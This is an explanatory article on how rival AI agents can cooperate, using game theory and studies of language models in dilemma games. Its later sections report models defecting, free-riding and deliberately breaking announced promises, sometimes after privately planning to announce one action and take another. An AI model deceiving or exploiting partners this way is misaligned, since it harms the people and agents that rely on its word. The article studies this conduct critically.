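# How rival AI agents can cooperate when each could exploit the others

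## What rivals gain by cooperating and why each can be exploited

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions, such as placing orders or negotiating prices, to pursue a goal its owner has set. Agents with different owners increasingly deal with one another, and their owners rarely want exactly the same thing. Cecilia Elena Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, describes a shift from mostly cooperative dealings between one model and one user to dealings among many parties with partly conflicting motives. Researchers study how rival agents can carry out a plan together when each could gain by cheating. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

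Suppose two coffee roasters in the same city each use an AI purchasing agent to buy beans from the same importer. The roasters are rivals because they sell to the same cafés, so a shortage at one means extra sales for the other. But a full container costs less per kilo than two part-loads, and neither roaster can fill a container alone. To place a joint order, each agent has to tell the other which beans it needs and then hold off buying while they settle the details. Either agent could use that time to secretly reserve the scarcest beans for itself, leaving none for the partner that waited.

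*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts such situations by how far the players' interests agree. They range from those where whatever helps one player helps the others to those where one player's gain always comes with another's loss. Cooperation is impossible only at the second extreme. The roasters are somewhere in the middle, in what game theorists call a mixed-motive game, and Dafoe and colleagues think most situations are of this kind. They cite a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can face, when games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes. The great majority of these games contain some common interest, though the catalogue does not show how often real agents meet each one.

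### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The roasters' problem has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known mixed-motive game. The name comes from a story in which police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Here, cooperating means keeping to the joint order, and defecting means buying privately first. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, and the table lists agent A's payoff first.

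| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives A exactly 1 more in either case, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, A expects 2p from cooperating and 1 + 2p from defecting, so defecting is better whatever A believes about B. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

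Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can do better by deviating alone (Halpern 2008, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*). An agent that switches from mutual defection to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. Nor is an outcome where one agent exploits the other, because the victim can move from 0 to 1 by defecting. An equilibrium can still be worse for both players than another outcome, and here each agent gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

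The order of the payoffs matters more than their particular values. In a social dilemma, each player has a reason to defect, yet all do better if all cooperate. Let R be the reward for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection, T the temptation payoff for a lone defector and S the payoff for its victim. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) gives the usual conditions for such a dilemma, which are that R exceeds both P and S, that 2R exceeds T + S, and that either T exceeds R or P exceeds S. The condition on 2R means that two agents can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. On the payoffs above, they would average 1.5 a round that way, less than the 2 they get by cooperating throughout. The payoffs can also differ between players. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) writes the temptations separately for each player, so a large roaster and a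 small one can be in the same dilemma with quite different sums at stake.

### Greed and fear

An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has two reasons to defect. It may want to exploit a partner that cooperates or protect itself from one that defects. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the first motive greed, measured as T − R, and the second fear, measured as P − S. Both differences equal 1 in the roasters' game.

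Cooperation can fail even when neither agent would gain by exploiting a partner that cooperates. Suppose the importer will ship the container only if both agents commit their budgets by Friday. If both commit, each gets 4. An agent that commits alone gets nothing, because the season's beans have sold out by the time its money is returned. An agent that buys from a local wholesaler instead gets 3 whatever its partner does. This is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

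Neither agent in this game gains by cheating, because abandoning a committed partner lowers its own payoff from 4 to 3. But each may doubt that the other will join. Joining has an expected payoff of 4p, where p is the chance that the partner joins, and the safe option of going to the wholesaler yields 3, so an agent should join only if p is at least 75%. An agent that is 70% sure of its partner expects 2.8 from the joint order and sensibly chooses the wholesaler. If both agents reason this way, each gets 3 instead of 4, even though neither has cheated.

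The same threshold applies to whole populations. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (Karev, 2024) models a large population in which strategies spread when they earn more than average. Let A be what a player loses by abandoning a partner that joins (4 − 3 = 1), and B what it loses by joining a partner that stays away (3 − 0 = 3). Once the share of players choosing the safe option exceeds A/(A + B), here one quarter, the whole population moves toward that option; below that share, it moves toward joining. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the stag hunt that Dafoe and colleagues use, a joint hunt pays 1, a lone hunter loses 1.2 and the safe option pays 0, so a player must be about 55% confident that its partner will join for hunting to be worthwhile.

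Greed can also occur without fear. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight they crash, so a driver who expects the other to go straight does better by swerving. The table uses Dafoe and colleagues' payoffs for Chicken; *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) identifies the equilibria of all three games.

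| Game | R | T | S | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Nash equilibria without random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 3 | both join, or both play safe |
| Chicken | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | one swerves, the other goes straight |

This difference determines whether talking helps. If A announces that it will join the stag hunt and B believes it, B joins, and A then does best by keeping its word. Dafoe and colleagues call such an announcement self-committing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the same announcement is worthless, because A would get a payoff of 3 by betraying a partner that believed it. Messages like these, which bind no one and don't change the payoffs, are called cheap talk. They can dispel fear when fear is the only obstacle to cooperation, but they have no effect on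 greed.

A defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is hard to interpret because a greedy agent and a merely distrustful one make the same move. Language models' defections are also hard to interpret because, as Tilli stresses, their choices in such games change with the wording of the scenario.

### Agents that want to beat each other

So far each agent has cared only about its own score, but a rival may also care about the other's. An agent with rivalry weight β maximises its own payoff minus β times its rival's. At β = 0 it is indifferent to its rival's payoff, and at β = 1 it cares only about the difference between the two. Karev takes this formula from earlier work on spite by John Morgan and Ken Steiglitz and applies it to the payoffs of the roasters' dilemma.

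| Outcome for an agent | Own payoff, rival's payoff | Value at β = 0 | Value at β = 0.5 | Value at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| It alone defects | 3, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It alone cooperates | 0, 3 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Rivalry raises the gain from defecting and lowers the gain from cooperating. Whatever the partner does, an agent gains 1 + 2β by defecting, which triples from 1 to 3 as β goes from 0 to 1. The advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection is 1 − β, which falls from 1 to 0. At β = 1, two agents cannot both gain by cooperating in any game, because one agent's lead is the other's deficit and the two always add up to zero. If a better deal with the importer saved both roasters the same amount, the gap between them would stay the same, so neither agent would have a reason to pursue it. Dafoe and colleagues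 observe that adding a third player, such as another roaster, usually gives at least one pair something to gain together, even if only at the third's expense.

Rivalry can turn the stag hunt, where otherwise only distrust prevents cooperation, into a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that deserts a committed partner loses 1 but makes the partner lose 4, so desertion becomes attractive when 4β exceeds 1, or β exceeds 0.25. Below that threshold, rivalry still raises the confidence an agent needs before joining to 3/(4(1 − β)). At β = 0.1, the agent needs 83% confidence, compared with 75% without rivalry.

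There is often a plain business reason to build an agent like this. *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, 2005) gives the case of a closed market, where a competitor's loss today is likely to mean profit for oneself later. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) mentions bidders for radio spectrum who gain an edge if cash-strapped rivals overpay, and works out how the motive changes bidding. If the importer sells its last lot to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, an agent with no rivalry can do no better than bid what the lot is worth to it. But suppose the agent puts a weight of 1 on its rival's loss, and faces an honest rival whose valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its best bid is then halfway between its own valuation and 1, so it bids 0.8 for a lot it values at 0.6. It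 sometimes wins and overpays, but it more than makes up for this by driving up the price whenever the rival wins. The 2003 paper argues that its model fits overbidding in laboratory auctions better than the leading alternatives, though those bidders were people.

Contest rules can produce the same motive in an agent whose designer feels no ill will. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which a player can occasionally inflict a loss of 100 on its opponent without being detected or losing anything itself. A player has no reason to do this if the organisers pay players in proportion to their own scores, but always has one if they reward rank. A ranked tournament between two contestants is a game of pure conflict, and two clear favourites in a larger tournament may be in the same position whenever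 they meet. Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups, having each group play only against the other, and ranking players within their own group, so that nobody competes for a place against an opponent it can harm. The drawback is that each strategy meets about half as many opponents.

Training might have a similar effect. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton conjecture in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that developers who select agents on relative performance may end up with agents that value others' failure for its own sake, but they report no experiment. They distinguish spite from punishment meant to deter cheating. An agent with β = 0 may still retaliate harshly if doing so protects its own future payoff.

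### Agreements with and without an enforcer

A promise alone cannot hold the joint order together, so something has to change the payoff from defecting. An outside enforcer, such as a court or the importer's trading platform, could do this. If the platform charges an agent more than 1 for buying privately during a joint order, defecting earns less than 2 against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. For more rivalrous agents, the charge must exceed 1 + 2β. The arrangement also depends on the enforcer noticing the private purchase.

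A self-enforcing agreement has no such outsider to enforce it and lasts only while each party prefers to keep it, so it must at least be a Nash equilibrium. The joint order is an equilibrium in the stag hunt, where the agents have little rivalry, but they must trust each other enough to begin. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is not an equilibrium if the agents meet only once, although the prospect of further rounds can give them a reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues note that a conditional commitment can also do this. If A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. But A has to be unable to back out, because once B has cooperated, A would get 3 by defecting.

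### What makes a joint plan sound

Nash equilibrium covers only one player deviating at a time and assumes that players deviate only for gain. Both assumptions are risky among rivals. In a game Halpern describes, everyone gets 1 if all choose 0, but any two players who switch to 1 together get 2 each and the rest get nothing. No player gains by switching alone, so all choosing 0 is an equilibrium, but any pair can gain by switching together. Halpern calls a plan k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players gains by deviating. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) adds that the test should let coalition members talk freely, which is sensible for software that can exchange messages in private.

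Resilience does not protect agents from a partner that breaks down, follows altered instructions or has a motive the others failed to foresee. Halpern's example is a group at a bargaining table. If all stay, each gets 2; if anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, but a single departure leaves everyone who stays with nothing. Halpern therefore also requires immunity. A plan is t-immune if up to t deviators cannot make any of the remaining players worse off. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is resilient against one player and immune against none. Some games have no plan that meets stronger combinations of resilience and immunity, though a trusted third party can sometimes make one possible.

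A joint plan is sound when no member gains by deviating and the others are protected if one deviates anyway. Under strict immunity, the others lose nothing. A weaker standard requires only that they get at least what they could have had by staying out. The joint plan in the stag hunt fails even the weaker standard, because an abandoned agent gets 0 and could have had 3 by staying out.

For rivals, the two halves of soundness are connected because a deviator gains partly by harming its partner. If an abandoned agent in the stag hunt could salvage 2 instead of 0, it would lose 2 rather than 4 when its partner deserted, and desertion would tempt only partners with β above one half, rather than one quarter.

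## What AI agents do when nothing enforces cooperation

If no platform fines a defector and no later round lets a partner retaliate, game theory predicts that both roasters' agents will buy privately. But most current AI agents run on language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing and do not always act as the theory predicts. Researchers have tested them in games without communication and in games where the agents first say what they will do.

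### Playing without talking

A common test is the public goods game, which extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to groups. Each of four players either gives its points to a common project or keeps them. The experimenters double the points given and divide them equally among all four players, including those who gave nothing. Each point given returns only half a point to the giver, so a player does better by keeping its points, whatever the others do. But if all four give, each ends up with twice the points it started with.

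Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used this game to test whether models cooperate less when they reason more. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a single round 100 times in each condition. When the model answered at once, it gave its points in 96% of trials. When it first reasoned through five or six steps, a technique called chain of thought, cooperation dropped by about 60%. With fifteen steps, the cooperation rate was 33%. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

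However, some of the drop may come from the instructions in the intermediate steps rather than from thinking longer. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in the example that Li and Shirado give, the last of the five was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 single-round trials.

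| Ordinary model → reasoning version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same, with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair of models, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even before reasoning was added, while Claude cooperated more than 90% of the time even with reasoning. Claude is the cleanest of the four comparisons because it is one model with reasoning switched on or off, whereas the models in the other pairs may differ in more than how long they reason. So reasoning can lower cooperation sharply, but which developer's model is playing matters at least as much.

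Whether the drop is a fault depends on the partner. In a single round, a player earns the most by keeping its points, and players who don't give can exploit GPT-4o's near-automatic giving. Li and Shirado showed this by putting GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o cooperated almost always and earned 3,932 points on average. Groups of o1 cooperated about a fifth of the time and earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o's cooperation rate began at 95% and o1's at 20%, and the overall rate ended below 50%. Within every mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by exploiting its contributions, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. The o1 agents did cooperate more when they played with GPT-4o, so they were not unconditional defectors.

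*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer experiment in which seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute to a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the agents. The agents could not talk, and the experimenters reshuffled their names every round so that no agent could track another across rounds. The prompts gave the agents no goal, so free-riding is harder to explain as obedience to instructions.

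Some enforcement was possible here, because in each round an agent could join a group whose members could reward one another or punish one another at a cost. Without punishment, each agent would have earned 52 tokens a round if everyone had contributed fully and 40 if nobody had contributed.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
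| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

The four ordinary models all contributed more than any of the reasoning models, and o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of cases. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, although its payoff fell. At high effort, contributions of 12.6 tokens should have given each agent a payoff of about 47.5 a round, but the agents averaged 37, less than if they had all done nothing. Punishment can explain the gap, because it takes one token from the punisher and three from the target, and no other move in the game destroys tokens.

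A model's behavior in one game can be a poor guide to its behavior in another. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3% of Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemmas but contributed more than 70% of its tokens in this experiment. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or early 2025. The evidence on newer models comes from games in which the agents also make promises.

### When a promise is worth believing

Cheap talk works best when both agents want to follow the same plan and only need to agree on which one. Suppose the roasters' container can leave from a northern or a southern port, and the order succeeds only if both agents name the same port. An agent that says it will name the northern port has no reason to name the southern one afterwards, so its partner can believe it.

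In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate doesn't show what the speaker intends, because honest and dishonest speakers gain equally from being believed. An honest speaker's payoff rises from 0 to 2, and a dishonest speaker's rises from 1 to 3.

The stag hunt is harder to judge. The promise to join is self-committing there, but Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that this is not enough. In his version, each player gets 9 if both join and 7 if both play safe. If only one joins, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. The roasters could face payoffs like these if the wholesaler charged less when only one of them bought there.

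A speaker that intends to play safe in Aumann's game still wants its partner to join, because that raises its own payoff from 7 to 8. It will therefore promise to join, as a sincere speaker would. Since every speaker would make this promise, it can't make the listener more confident that the speaker will join. The listener should join only if the probability p that the speaker will join is at least 87.5%, where the expected payoff from joining (9p) equals the expected payoff from playing safe (7 + p).

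Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin took up this objection in *Cheap Talk* (1996). They distinguished a self-committing message from a self-signalling one, which the speaker wants the listener to believe only if it is true. The promise to join in Aumann's game is self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin granted the force of his argument, but suspected that talking would still help the players a good deal in reaching the joint hunt. There is some reason to agree with them, since a speaker that expects its partner to believe it gets 9 by joining and only 8 by not joining. Lying therefore benefits only a speaker that has ruled out joining before it speaks.

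Aumann's objection does not apply to the roasters' original stag hunt. The wholesaler option pays 3 whatever the partner does, so an agent that plans to use it gains nothing by misleading the other. With rivalry weight β, however, that agent values the outcome at 3 − 3β if both buy from the wholesaler, but at 3 if its partner commits alone and gets nothing. It therefore gains 3β by misleading its partner. Even a rivalry weight too small to make an agent desert a partner it expects to commit gives it a reason to lie.

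### Promises that the experimenters wrote

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from six developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six well-known games of one round each.

| Game | Choice | Payoff to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | cheap or expensive dish | enjoyment of 5 or 10, minus an equal share of the bill (dishes cost 2 or 8) |
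| Public Goods | contribute 0 to 5 tokens | tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the pool |
| Tragedy of the Commons | catch 0 to 5 fish | own catch, or 0 for everyone if the total exceeds 3 fish per agent |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering; otherwise 1 if someone else volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| El Farol Bar | go or stay home | 10 for going if fewer than half go, −5 for going if half or more do; 0 for staying |
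| Weakest Link | effort from 0 to 5 | 3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 2 times own effort |

Weakest Link is close to the stag hunt. An agent gains nothing when the others work harder than it does, so it has no reason to persuade them to work harder than it will. The Diner's Dilemma resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a group of five, the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1.2 to its share of the bill, so every diner prefers it. Whatever a diner orders, it wants the others to order the cheap dish.

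The experimenters wrote the announcements themselves. They gave each model the rules, told it what it and the others had publicly announced, and asked for its actual choice. They tested every distinct combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five, putting each case to each model five times and keeping the most common answer. They counted a broken promise whenever that answer differed from the model's announcement. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

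Breaking a promise can sometimes help the group rather than harm it. Suppose three agents share the lake, which collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. One agent announces that it will catch 2 fish, and the other two announce 4 each. If all three keep their promises, they catch ten fish and get nothing. If the first agent catches 1 fish instead of 2, it breaks its promise but saves the lake and earns 1. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted broken promises into four types, judging each as if the other agents had kept theirs.

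| Type of deviation | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | How often models took the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | gains | none or better | 72.9% |
| Selfish | gains | worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | no gain, or a loss | better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | no gain, or a loss | none or worse | 19.3% |

The percentages count only cases in which a deviation of that type was possible. Models were about twice as likely to take a gain that harmed nobody as one that harmed the group. Some "sabotage" may have been a failed gamble. If an agent announces it will volunteer and then doesn't, and no one else has offered, everyone loses 5, but the agent may have hoped that someone else would step in.

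Assigning the announcements gave every model the same temptations, but it also limits what we can conclude from the 56.6% figure. A model that ignores its announcement and always takes the action with the highest payoff orders the expensive dish in the Diner's Dilemma, breaking its promise in the half of cases where the announcement said "cheap". In Public Goods, it contributes nothing, which matches only one of the six possible announcements, so it breaks its promise 83% of the time. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke their promises exactly 50% and 83% of the time in these games, at every group size. They gave the assigned promises no weight, but they did not choose those promises in order to deceive anyone.

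Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break one it chose itself. That is plausible, but a model might give less weight to a promise it did not choose. The instructions also encouraged models to break promises, because they told every model to maximise its payout and did not mention honesty. Even so, Qwen3-30B kept all its promises in Public Goods.

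The study also had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasons given for 20,428 broken promises on a scale from no mention of the announcement to open discussion of strategy. In 54% of cases, the reasons never acknowledged the broken promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models break promises without stated awareness, but their counts show this for only four of the nine. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano left more than 85% of their broken promises unacknowledged, and the larger Qwen3-235B left 21%. The prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model that did not mention its promise may still have taken it into account.

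### Promises that the agents made themselves

A companion study dealt with the main limitation by letting the agents write their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick through the same six games in groups of five, for ten rounds at a time. Each round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately wrote down what it intended to do, what it would announce and how it would react to the others.
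2. The agents announced their intended actions in turn, each seeing the announcements made before its own.
3. After seeing all the announcements, each agent privately chose its action.

The agents then learned what everyone had done and rated their trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. They used these ratings to plan the next round. The study covered 126 conditions, 18 with a single model and 108 with a mixture of two, and repeated each one 20 times. The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model.

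| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Public Goods | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Weakest Link | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

Each model's honesty varied from game to game. Llama broke a tenth of its promises in one game and nearly all of them in two others. Cheap-talk theory partly explains this pattern. In Weakest Link, where an agent has nothing to gain by exaggerating, GPT and Claude broke fewer promises than in any other game. Claude's agents announced maximum effort from the first round, delivered it every time and earned the highest possible payoff of 5.

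GPT's agents did what they announced about 85% of the time in Weakest Link but earned only 0.62 on average. None of them ever earned more than 3, which means that the five members of a group never all chose an effort of 4 or more. Their honesty was of limited use because they never announced an ambitious plan.

Rates also changed over the ten rounds, and agents that lied less did not always cooperate more. In Public Goods, both GPT and Claude broke nearly every announcement in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. Each agent's average payoff in this game is 5 plus half the average contribution, so contributions can be calculated from payoffs. GPT's agents finished at 5.03, which means they still contributed almost nothing but had stopped announcing that they would contribute more. Claude's rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which means they were contributing an average of about 2 tokens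 out of 5 by the end. Llama's contributions fell from about 2 tokens to less than half a token, and it kept breaking around 90% of its announcements.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest models in any of the four studies, do not follow a single trend. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 ended up free-riding, while Claude learned to cooperate partially. In the Diner's Dilemma, both ordered the expensive dish in almost every round. Claude's rate of broken promises there fell from 100% to between 6% and 28% because it began to say truthfully that it would order the expensive dish.

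When agents broke their announcements, they had usually planned to. In the Diner's Dilemma, the private plan already described the deviation in at least 98% of cases for all three models. An agent would write that it meant to announce one dish and order the other, and then do so. But in four of the 17 combinations of model and game with any broken announcements, fewer than half of the breaks were in the plan. For GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the share was only 4.5%, so agents that broke their announcements had mostly meant them and changed course after hearing the others.

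The planning stage may have encouraged deception. It instructed the agent to maximise its outcome, then to give its intended action and its public announcement as separate items, which implied that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan is just more text from the model and may not reflect the process that produced its choice.

### When a broken promise does harm

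In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, every agent in every Llama group lost 5, which happens only if nobody volunteers. Llama's agents also broke 98% of their announcements, so nearly all of them had said they would volunteer and then didn't. Claude's groups did just as badly in their first round, after 60% of agents had offered to volunteer. An offer to volunteer gives the other agents a reason not to, and breaking it does the most damage when they hold back.

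Llama's agents broke almost as many promises in the Diner's Dilemma, but this time the result was good, because they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Each of the five diners gets a payoff of 3 if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one. Llama's groups averaged 2.99. GPT's agents broke their word at nearly the same rate, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and they earned exactly 2.00.

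Llama's broken promises were harmless for two reasons. Each diner that announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one saved each of the others 1.2, so anyone who had believed the announcement did better than expected. And none of the diners responded to the announcements by ordering the expensive dish themselves. Counting broken promises cannot distinguish this behaviour from GPT's, and neither could the agents' ratings of one another. Llama's diners gave one another an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, slightly below the 1.17 among GPT's agents. They rated one another on whether they had kept their word and overlooked that they were cooperating.

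In the El Farol game, Llama's agents said they would go to the bar, but nearly all of them stayed home. This harmed nobody but was wasteful, because two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each.

### Mixing models from different developers

How much the Llama agents earned from cooperative dinners depended on who else was at the table. When one Claude agent joined four Llama agents and announced first, it averaged 5.99 a round by ordering the expensive dish and letting the others pay for most of it. The Llama agents' average fell from 2.99 to 1.95. A single GPT agent in the same position earned 4.15.

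A lone Llama agent among four others did worse still. The table gives average payoffs when it announced first.

| Group | Llama agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |

The gap opened in the first round and lasted through all ten. Llama lost more when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama acts as though the others' announcements were binding and orders cheaply when they promise to, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding and order what they like.

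The payoffs only partly fit this explanation. If the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish, Llama's earnings imply that it ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude, compared with nearly all rounds with other Llama agents. It adjusted to its partners, but not enough to protect itself. Shi and colleagues also measured how often one agent's action matched another's announcement. Llama's actions matched GPT's announcements 52% of the time, and GPT's matched Llama's 43% of the time, a small difference in the expected direction. With Claude, the difference was in the opposite direction: Llama's actions matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, and Claude's matched Llama's 80% of the time. The measure is crude because matches can be coincidental, but it leaves the cause of Llama's losses uncertain, even though Llama certainly did not treat its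 own announcements as binding.

Claude and GPT did not exploit each other in the Diner's Dilemma. Both ordered the expensive dish throughout, and both earned 2.00 in groups with one agent of one model and four of the other. Their trust scores rose as their announcements became more truthful, but neither model gained anything from the trust.

Agents can also earn unequal amounts without exploiting each other. In the El Farol game, one Claude agent playing with four Llama agents averaged 7.40 while the others got 0.04. But the Llama agents also stayed home and earned almost nothing when they played only with each other, so Claude took nothing from them by going. In the Diner's Dilemma, agents that order cheap meals do lose money to those that order expensive ones, because they share the bill. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a rule defining what an announcement commits an agent to would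 remove those losses.

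## Retaliation and reputation

If the roasters' agents expect to share another container next month, an agent that cheats now may lose its partner's cooperation later, and that loss can outweigh the gain from cheating. The prospect of retaliation can then keep both agents to the joint order without a court or a platform, provided they are likely enough to meet again.

### How likely the next round must be

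The continuation probability, δ, is the chance after each round that the same two agents play again. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so at δ = 0.8 they play five rounds on average. Suppose both agents follow the grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting in every later round.

An agent that keeps cooperating gets 2 in each round, which is worth 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 7. The two are equal at δ = 1/2, so the threat works only if another round is at least 50% likely. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

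Rivals need a longer future together to sustain cooperation. An agent with rivalry weight β values mutual cooperation at 2 − 2β, lone defection at 3 and mutual defection at 1 − β. Substituting these into the same formula gives a threshold of (1 + 2β)/(2 + β), which rises with β.

| Rivalry weight β | Lowest δ at which cooperation lasts | Average number of rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
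| 0.25 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | no end |

At β = 1, the threat of retaliation doesn't deter an agent from defecting, because the agent values mutual defection exactly as much as mutual cooperation. If the two agents differ in β, the threshold for cooperation depends on the more rivalrous one.

The formula also has a simpler interpretation. In the roasters' game, cooperating always lowers an agent's payoff for that round by 1 + 2β, and its partner's cooperation always raises it by 2 + β. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's last move. If the agent cooperates in one round, the partner will cooperate in the next, so cooperating is worthwhile when δ(2 + β) is at least 1 + 2β, the same threshold as for permanent punishment.

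Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models take δ into account. They ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with two copies each of two models and ten classic rules, including grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored above average in one phase gained copies in the next. The prompt stated the chance that a match would end after each round. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim, so the threshold was again 1/2.

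| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini cooperated when δ was above the threshold and almost never when it was below. GPT-4o-mini cooperated most in the tournament where retaliation could not protect it, and no copies of it remained by the third phase. It played less badly than its extinction suggests, because the rule for handing out copies magnified small differences in score. It averaged 2.17 points a move, compared with Gemini's 2.21. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

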